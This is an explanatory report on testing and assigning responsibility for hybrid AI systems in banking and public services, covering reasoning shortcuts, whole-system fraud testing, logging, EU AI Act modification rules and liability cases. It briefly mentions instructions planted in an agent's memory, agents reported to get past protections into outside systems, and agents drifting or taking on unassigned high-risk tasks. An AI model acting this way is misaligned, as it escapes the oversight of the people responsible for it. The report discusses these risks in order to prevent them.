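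Sometimes even complete data can't teach a network to tell two concepts apart. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mixes up the two will still stop every time it should. If engineers then reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are people in the road. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the rules. The stopping rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike, so the network can't learn the difference from correct stops.

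Version C's fraud model doesn't have this problem, because engineers train it directly on payments marked as fraudulent. But suppose the bank replaces it with a network that names two causes, "stolen card" and "customer deceived by a scammer", and a rule that holds the payment in either case. If the engineers still train the network only on which payments were fraudulent, it could confuse the causes without holding a wrong payment. The error would matter once the bank added a rule to block the card for the first cause and phone the customer for the second.

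The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained networks to compare each new image with a few labelled examples of every concept. On a digit task, one labelled image per digit raised the F1 score from 4% to 96%. This score combines the share of a concept's instances that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that concept.

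The method helped much less on real road scenes. With 126 labelled images, the score rose only from 8% to 16%, and the results varied by about 15 points, more than the gain. On a task with coloured shapes, leaving one concept without a labelled example cut the score from 94% to 65%.

Accuracy on the final answers can't reveal a shortcut, so testers should also label a sample of the intermediate concepts and measure accuracy on those. If labeling takes too much work, they can train several copies of the network and compare how each one reads the same inputs. Copies that agree on the totals but disagree on the digits have probably found different shortcuts. Agreement on the digits is only weak evidence that there is no shortcut, because all the copies may have found the same one.

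### A solver that checks welfare letters

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested a hybrid on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. When a county refuses or stops benefits, it has to send the applicant a letter with the legal reason. The hybrid checks whether that reason can support the decision:

1. OpenAI's language model o1 translates the regulations into formal rules, each linked to its section number.
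2. The same model translates the county's explanation, and other software extracts the facts from the record of the applicant's appeal.
3. A solver checks whether the rules, facts, explanation and decision can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of rules that conflict with the letter.

The researchers used 50 real cases, ten in each of five areas such as income and citizenship. They ran each case once as it was and once with the outcome reversed. For example, a letter about excessive income was changed so that it appeared to approve the benefits. The solver gave the right verdict in about 98% of the 100 tests, and all its errors were in cases about student status. It was worse at identifying the rule responsible, with F1 scores from 51% for income to 83% for citizenship.

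The result is promising, but the test was easy. Approving benefits because someone earns too much is a blatant contradiction, and each case depended on a single provision. Real letters are more likely to contain a wrong figure or overlook an exception. The same model translated the regulations and the letters, so if it misread a term the same way in both, the solver would not detect the error.

The paper's worked example shows how a questionable fact can get through. A county stopped the benefits of a man who lived alone and had a monthly income of $2,678.41. The hearing record gives two income limits, an ordinary one of $1,354 and a higher one of $2,082 for some households. The county's calculation used $1,354, but the solver received $2,082. The man's income was above both limits, so the verdict was the same. For someone with a monthly income of $1,700, the choice of limit would have decided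 the case, and the solver's logic would have been valid with either number.

The tool can still help an applicant by identifying the provisions to argue about in an appeal. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla present it as a check on the explanation, not as proof that the decision was correct.

### List each rule with its owner and legal source

The bank should start its own check of a hybrid system with the system's rules. It should record each rule's exact wording and location in the software, who may change it, and which law or policy it implements. The 5,000-euro limit, for example, comes from the bank's own policy, while a deadline for reporting unauthorised payments comes from payments law. A lawyer should then compare each rule with its source, because software tests can only show whether the code follows the rule.

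Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at this point. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while on welfare. The scheme had no learned component. Its software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

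For example, someone might have earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, when they had no income. The software would spread the 26,000 dollars over the whole year, making it look as if the person had hidden 1,000 dollars a fortnight while on benefits. Unless they could produce old payslips, that average could become the basis for a debt.

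In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.7 billion dollars from roughly 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. The software did the division correctly, so testing the code would not have revealed the problem.

### Look for conflicts and gaps

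Rules that are each correct can still conflict. Suppose the bank adds a rule to release all payments to the tax office immediately. A customer's first tax payment, for 7,200 euros, now falls under both this rule and the 5,000-euro limit on payments to new payees. If nobody decides which rule takes priority, the outcome will depend on the order of the lines in the code.

Gaps are harder to notice because no rule mentions them. Version C's rules don't cover a payment for which the fraud model returns no score. If the software treats a missing score as zero, a failure of the model will release every payment that the 5,000-euro limit doesn't catch.

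Engineers can also use a solver to look for a payment that one rule would hold and another would release. It will either return an example or prove that none exists. For a small set of rules, software can try every combination of conditions, since ten yes-or-no conditions have only 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Testers should try values around each limit, such as 4,999.99, 5,000.00 and 5,000.01 euros, the same amounts in another currency, and split payments, such as two of 2,600 euros to the same new payee.

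### Test the learned part by group

A fraud model that flags 1% of honest payments overall may flag a much higher share in some groups. If a group makes 5% of the honest payments and the model flags 4% of those, that group receives a fifth of all false alerts.

The Dutch tax authority used a learned risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications officials would check manually. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International reported the same year that the officials doing the checks received no information about why the model gave an application a high score.

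Harsh rules made the skewed selection more damaging. The tax authority often demanded a full year's benefits back over a small mistake, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. Because the selection was skewed, some groups faced these rules more often than others. The model was only one of several ways parents came under suspicion, so it doesn't explain the whole scandal, which led the government to resign in January 2021.

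Skewed selection can also produce data that appear to support it. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 5% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. Officials check 100 applications from the first group and 20 from the second, and find five mistakes in the first and one in the second. If engineers retrain the model on the mistakes found, the first group will look five times as risky.

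To avoid this, the bank should investigate a random sample of payments from every group, including payments the model did not flag. It should then compare the groups on false alerts and missed fraud. Removing nationality from the model's inputs isn't enough, because other facts, such as the country a customer sends money to, can act as a substitute.

### Test the whole system

Suppose version C handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. These figures are illustrative and leave out the 5,000-euro limit. The score flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the honest ones, which produces 800 true alerts and 9,990 false ones. Only 7.4% of the alerts are true, because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1.

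To spare honest customers, the bank adds a rule that holds a flagged payment only if the customer has never paid that payee before. The rule keeps 70% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones.

| | Fraudulent payments held | Honest payments held | Share of holds that are fraud | Share of all fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | 80% |
| Score and rule | 560 | 1,998 | 21.9% | 56% |

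The share of holds that are justified has almost tripled, but 440 fraudulent payments now get through instead of 200.

Separate tests could easily miss this. One team reports that the model catches 80% of fraud, and another reports that the rule removes 80% of the false alerts and keeps 70% of the true ones. Both reports are accurate and sound encouraging, but neither shows that the desk now misses 44% of fraud.

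Multiplying the two results gives the right answer only if the team tested the rule on payments that the model had already flagged. If the team instead found that 70% of all frauds go to new payees, the combined system could catch between 50% and 70% of frauds. It would catch 70% if the model flagged every fraud that went to a new payee, and 50% if all the frauds the model missed went to new payees. To find the actual figure, the bank has to run past payments with known outcomes through the complete desk.

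Testing the whole system also shows that the rule spares 7,992 honest payments but lets 240 more frauds through, or about one extra fraud for every 33 wrongful holds avoided. If the average fraud costs 900 euros, the bank pays about 27 euros to avoid each wrongful hold. That may be a fair price, but someone should decide deliberately whether to accept it.

Raising the score's cut-off may also be a better way to reduce the holds than the rule. The bank could test this by dropping the rule and raising the cut-off until the desk holds the same number of payments, 2,558. If the desk then catches more than 560 frauds, the rule is making the desk less effective.

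### Log which part decided

For every payment, the log should record the score, the model version, each rule the payment triggered, and the rule that decided the outcome. The bank can then work out whether the outcome would have been different without the score or without a particular rule.

| Payment | Score | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 euros to a familiar payee | 0.91 | Released | The new-payee rule, which overrode the alert |
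| 7,200 euros to a new payee | 0.12 | Held | The 5,000-euro limit |
| 300 euros to a new payee | 0.85 | Held | The score and the new-payee rule together |
| 300 euros to a new payee | 0.40 | Released | The score |

If the 60-euro payment turns out to be fraudulent, the model was right and the rule needs attention. If the last payment was the fraud, the model missed it. Of the 440 frauds that get through in the example, the model missed 200 and the rule released 240. Without this log, the bank might respond by retraining the model, which would not stop the 240 frauds that the rule released.

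## When the system changes or fails

A test result applies only to the version of the desk that the bank tested. If the supplier replaces the language model in June, the error rate measured in May describes the old system, even though the desk keeps the same name, screen and entry in the bank's records. Consumer products change this way too. According to Darous, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat launched in February 2024, gained web search that November, and could connect to other companies' applications from May 2026.

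### Which checks lapse after a change

After any change, the bank should answer the four classification questions again and then determine which test results are still valid. Five changes are especially easy to overlook.

Version A, the drafting assistant, was graded low risk because its text went only to a clerk. If a new send button lets the clerk send that text to the customer with one click, a wrong sentence can become a promise the bank has to keep. If the model can also send the text and determines when to do so, the assistant has become an agent.

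When a supplier replaces the underlying model, every test result that depended on the old model's output is no longer valid. Tests of the payment software remain valid because it blocks a 201-euro refund whatever the model requests. A bank that rents its model should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It can also run a small set of saved cases every day to help detect changes the supplier doesn't announce.

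Retraining the fraud model can increase false alerts even if the cut-off stays the same. The model in the earlier example flagged 1% of 999,000 honest payments. If the retrained model flags 1.5%, it produces almost 5,000 more false alerts.

A manager can raise an agent's approval limit from 200 to 500 euros in a minute without an engineer, so the change could easily escape review. The model is as accurate as before, but larger mistakes now go out unchecked.

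An agent's behaviour can change as its memory grows, even if nobody installs anything. Suppose version B keeps notes from past cases and reads them before each new one. A planted instruction that reaches the notes can then affect later customers. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority wants such memory divided by user and purpose, with strict time limits and a way to erase it.

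| Change | Checks that lapse | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant gains a send button | Risk grade, list of serious errors, answer on transparency duties | Grade the new action and test letters to customers. If the model can send, run all the agent checks |
| Supplier replaces the model | Error rates, success over repeated runs, resistance to planted instructions | Run the full test set before switching, then draw a fresh live sample |
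| Fraud score retrained | Fraud caught, honest payments held, comparison between groups | Run past payments through the whole desk, by group, and choose the cut-off again |
| Rule threshold moves | Risk grade of the affected actions, whole-system results, reviewer's workload and catch rate | Test values around the new limit, rerun the whole desk, plant harmful requests in the clerk's queue |
| Agent's memory grows | Any agent test that began with an empty memory | Rerun the tests with a copy of the live memory, and search it for other customers' data |

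Changing one part of a system can also make an unchanged part work worse. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, describes a hospital with several linked AI systems. One scores a patient's risk before an operation, and another uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are on the ward afterwards. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system's developers tested it with the old scores, so its alarms may get worse. For the same reason, the bank should retest everything that receives the changed part's output.

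Small changes also add up. If the bank accepts any update that raises wrongful holds by no more than 10%, five updates could raise them by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). The bank would catch this if it compared each new version with the original as well as the previous one.

### What "substantial modification" means

For high-risk systems, EU law has its own test for when a change requires a new assessment. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under point 23 of *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

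The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the provider made the change, that party becomes the provider. The new assessment may be limited in scope, because the Commission's general guide to product law says that providers don't need to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect.

This would apply to the overdraft desk, which scores customers' creditworthiness, but not to the payments desk, which isn't high-risk. Suppose the overdraft desk's provider wrote in the original assessment that it would retrain the scoring model every month on the past year's requests, and release the new version only if the refusal rate stayed between 15% and 25% and certain comparisons between groups held. A monthly update within those limits would be a planned change. An unplanned update that raised the refusal rate to 40% could well be a substantial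 modification.

Many cases in between are unclear. CERRE discusses a recruitment system whose user lowers the shortlisting cut-off through the supplier's settings page. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and CERRE leaves open whether the change is substantial. It also finds no clear answer when a system's purpose expands within one listed use, as it would if the bank began using its overdraft score for mortgages.

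The Act's wording adds to the doubt, because Article 3 covers changes that affect compliance, while *Recital 128*, as published on the European Commission's help desk, refers to any change that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. The article is the binding text, so the narrower reading should prevail. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question.

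Because planned changes don't count as substantial, providers have a reason to write broad plans. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime, which would suit the companies that supported its series or gave input, including Apple and Microsoft. But CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial one.

### Can an agent that drifts meet the Act's requirements?

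An agent can change without an update, which makes it hard to say when a modification took place. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. Choosing among documented tools or looking up documents is not a modification if the provider assessed that behaviour beforehand. Learning that changes the model's parameters after release may be a modification. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or builds up a memory that gradually changes its behaviour.

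From this they argue that some high-risk agents can't lawfully be sold in the EU:

1. The provider has to show that the agent still behaves within the limits of its original assessment.
2. An agent's output varies from run to run even when nothing has changed.
3. If nobody can reconstruct the tools, memory and rules the agent had at an earlier date, nobody can tell drift from this ordinary variation.
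4. The provider then can't know whether a substantial modification has happened, and can't meet the requirements on accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring.

A provider can accept all four steps of the argument and still avoid its conclusion, which applies only to drift that nobody can trace. An agent's memory, tool list and instructions are files, so engineers can trace changes to them by saving dated copies.

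Suppose a bank has an agent that decides overdraft requests and keeps notes from one case to the next. Each month, engineers run the same 400 past requests through the version saved in January and the current one. The two versions disagree on 30 requests. If the differences were random, the current version should be stricter in about half of the 30 and more lenient in the rest. If it is stricter in 25 and more lenient in 5, the cause is probably not chance, which would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tests. In that case the agent has drifted, and refusals across the 400 requests have risen by 5 percentage points.

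The provider can also plan for drift. Recital 128 exempts systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them. An agent whose memory grows arguably fits the recital's description of a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The provider could assess a range of acceptable results, enforce hard limits in separate software, and withdraw the agent if its results fall outside that range.

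This reply works for one agent with a saved memory, but it takes effort and has gaps. Replaying old requests won't show how the agent treats a new kind of customer. Limits on amounts won't stop the agent from refusing one group more often, so the provider also has to monitor outcomes by group. Nannini and colleagues find almost no validated methods for evaluating systems of several agents that influence one another. They cite one study that measured drift in such systems, but it found that performance declined unevenly, in ways current monitoring isn't designed to detect.

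The argument is also wrong about timing. The duties for uses such as credit scoring start only on 2 December 2027, but Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion "the current legal position" in April 2026. Until the duties start, an overdraft agent with untraceable drift doesn't breach them, though data protection and banking law still apply. Article 111 of the Act also mostly exempts systems already in use on the start date until their design changes significantly, so a later redesign could bring an old agent under the full rules.

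Providers lack an agreed way to prove compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. The argument therefore holds for agents whose memory grows without saved copies, and providers have about a year to stop building them.

### Tracing a refund to the wrong customer

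Suppose the bank combines its three versions into one system. The generative model summarises each complaint, the agent uses the summary to request refunds, and the fraud model and the written rules check each refund before the bank sends it. One day, the system sends 240 euros to the wrong person.

Anna Berg, customer 4417, had written that a ticket seller charged her twice. The money went to Jonas Lind, customer 4471. The log contains these entries:

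1. 09:02:10. The desk opens a case for customer 4417 and stores Berg's letter.
2. 09:02:14. The generative model writes a summary, which begins "Customer 4471 was charged twice".
3. 09:02:20. The agent requests the account of customer 4471, and the software allows it. The account has two charges of 240 euros, four minutes apart, because Lind bought two tickets.
4. 09:02:31. The agent requests a refund of the later charge.
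5. 09:02:31. The fraud model scores the refund 0.12. The cut-off is 0.80, so the desk doesn't hold it.
6. 09:02:32. The rule for refunds above 200 euros sends the request to a clerk.
7. 09:05:40. The clerk approves it after 11 seconds, without opening the letter.
8. 09:05:41. The program runs the refund tool, which pays Lind.

An investigator should look for the first entry where correct information became wrong. Here that is the summary, in which the model swapped two digits, but other failures followed. The case belonged to customer 4417, so the software should have refused to open any other account. It didn't, because an engineer had given the agent access to every customer to fix an unrelated fault. The clerk was the last person who could have stopped the payment.

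The score and the rule both worked. A refund to a real customer for a real purchase doesn't look like fraud, and the rule sent a large refund to a person, as its author intended. Retraining the model or lowering the limit would waste effort.

To confirm this, engineers can replay the case in a test copy and correct one thing at a time. With the right number in the summary, Berg gets her refund. With the wrong number but proper access limits, the software refuses at the third entry and nobody gets paid. Lowering the fraud score doesn't change the outcome. The replay should use the stored summary rather than a new one, because the model may well write the number correctly next time, which wouldn't rule out its original error as the cause.

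The access right is the first thing to repair, because correcting it stops every refund to a customer outside the case, whether the mistake came from the model, a planted instruction or a typing error.

A slightly different log would have led to a different diagnosis:

| Type of error | What the investigator would find | Log entries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The model received correct information and produced something wrong | The original letter, the full text given to the model, the model version, the output |
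| Rule error | The facts were right, but the rule gave a result the bank didn't want | The rule's wording and version, the values it received, the order in which the rules ran |
| Access error | The software allowed a request outside the case | The agent's identity, the customer the case belongs to, the rights in force at that moment, the decision to allow or refuse |
| Reviewer's error | The reviewer had the facts, the time and the power to refuse, and approved | What the screen displayed, which records the reviewer opened, the time spent, the length of the queue, the decision and the reason for it |

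The log needs both the original letter and the text given to the model, because scanning software converts one into the other. If the software had misread the number, the model would have accurately copied the wrong number. If Berg had written 4471 herself, neither the software nor the model would be at fault.

Logs often leave out what the reviewer saw. If the clerk's screen displayed only the summary, the clerk couldn't have spotted the wrong number, and whoever designed the screen is responsible for the failure. If the letter was one click away but 390 other requests were waiting, the bank's staffing is part of the cause. Nannini and colleagues argue that only a record of each human decision, with its reasons, can show that oversight took place and wasn't merely designed.

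Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. In Berg's case, the output was the number 4471, the decision was the request to refund a charge, and the action was the transfer of 240 euros to Lind. An investigator who had only the agent's closing message would not have any of these.

### Who answers to the customer

Berg doesn't need to know which part failed, because her claim is against the bank. The best-known decision on this point concerns Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after his trip, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

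In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In the tribunal's view, the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when the chatbot was simply part of the website. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

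The decision has limited legal weight because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings don't bind other courts. The case was also about a chatbot giving wrong information, not taking an action such as issuing a refund. Still, Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need any. It would presumably have reached the same result whether the chatbot used a language model or a list of scripted answers.

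The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, takes the same position on agents. On 8 October 2026 Richard Nevinson, a director at the ICO, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had just asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly got past protections and entered outside systems. His statement came in a press release and isn't a ruling, but it matches the ICO's position in its January 2026 report that organisations stay responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. The payments desk used Lind's personal data without a proper reason when it opened his account for Berg's case, and under the ICO's approach the bank can't blame the agent.

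### What the Product Liability Directive adds

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets injured people claim against a manufacturer if they show that its product was defective and caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

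Several of its rules concern systems that change. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. If a company refuses to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court presumes the product was defective, so the company could lose the case over a missing log.

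But the directive wouldn't help Berg. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss. Nannini and colleagues' example of strict liability is a financial agent that relies on outdated data and costs a client money. That looks mistaken, since the client has lost only money. An agent that wiped a family's photo archive would be a better example.

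People with purely financial losses have to rely on contract, banking law or national rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Dividing responsibility behind the scenes

Once the bank has compensated Berg, it may want to recover the cost from someone else. The failure trace matters here because each party should answer for what it controlled.

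| Party | What it controls | What it answers for | In Berg's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model updates, documentation | Duties on general-purpose models, its contract with the bank, and defects in the model that cause injury or damage | Probably nothing, since occasional misreadings are a known weakness |
| System provider | Instructions, tools, access rights, rules, screens | A design that lets one error through to a payment | The open access right |
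| Deployer | Purpose, staffing, monitoring, customers' data | Harm to customers and compliance in daily use | Berg's refund and the use of Lind's data |
| Reviewer | One decision at a time | Their own conduct, normally to their employer | Approval without opening the letter, if there was time to read it |

The bank built this desk, so it is both provider and deployer. If it had bought the desk, it could try to recover its loss from the supplier, depending on the contract.

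The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the approval. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which Fink warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. If a bank disciplined the clerk but left the access right open, the same refund would happen again.

### Where responsibility is unsettled

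An agent can take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. If an AI office assistant with access to staff files starts ranking job applicants while carrying out a broader request, it is doing a task the AI Act treats as high-risk. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, but here no one decided to change the purpose. CERRE concludes that the rule doesn't suit purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat linked agents as one system when their joint actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help with classification but wouldn't identify who is responsible.

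Companies in a supply chain may not know about each other's changes. CERRE finds no rule directly requiring a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider can avoid its duty to help a new provider by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. But another paragraph of the same article of the law requires component suppliers to help, with no such exception, and it is unclear which paragraph prevails.

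Data protection law has a similar problem. It gives most duties to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, but when an agent picks its own data sources during a task, it is hard to say who decided. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* explains that two parties who decide together are joint controllers and must agree who does what, though their shares needn't be equal. In Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), lawyers report that the ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), another of the ICO's directors, accepts that agents raise new questions about how the law applies and promises guidance in spring 2027.
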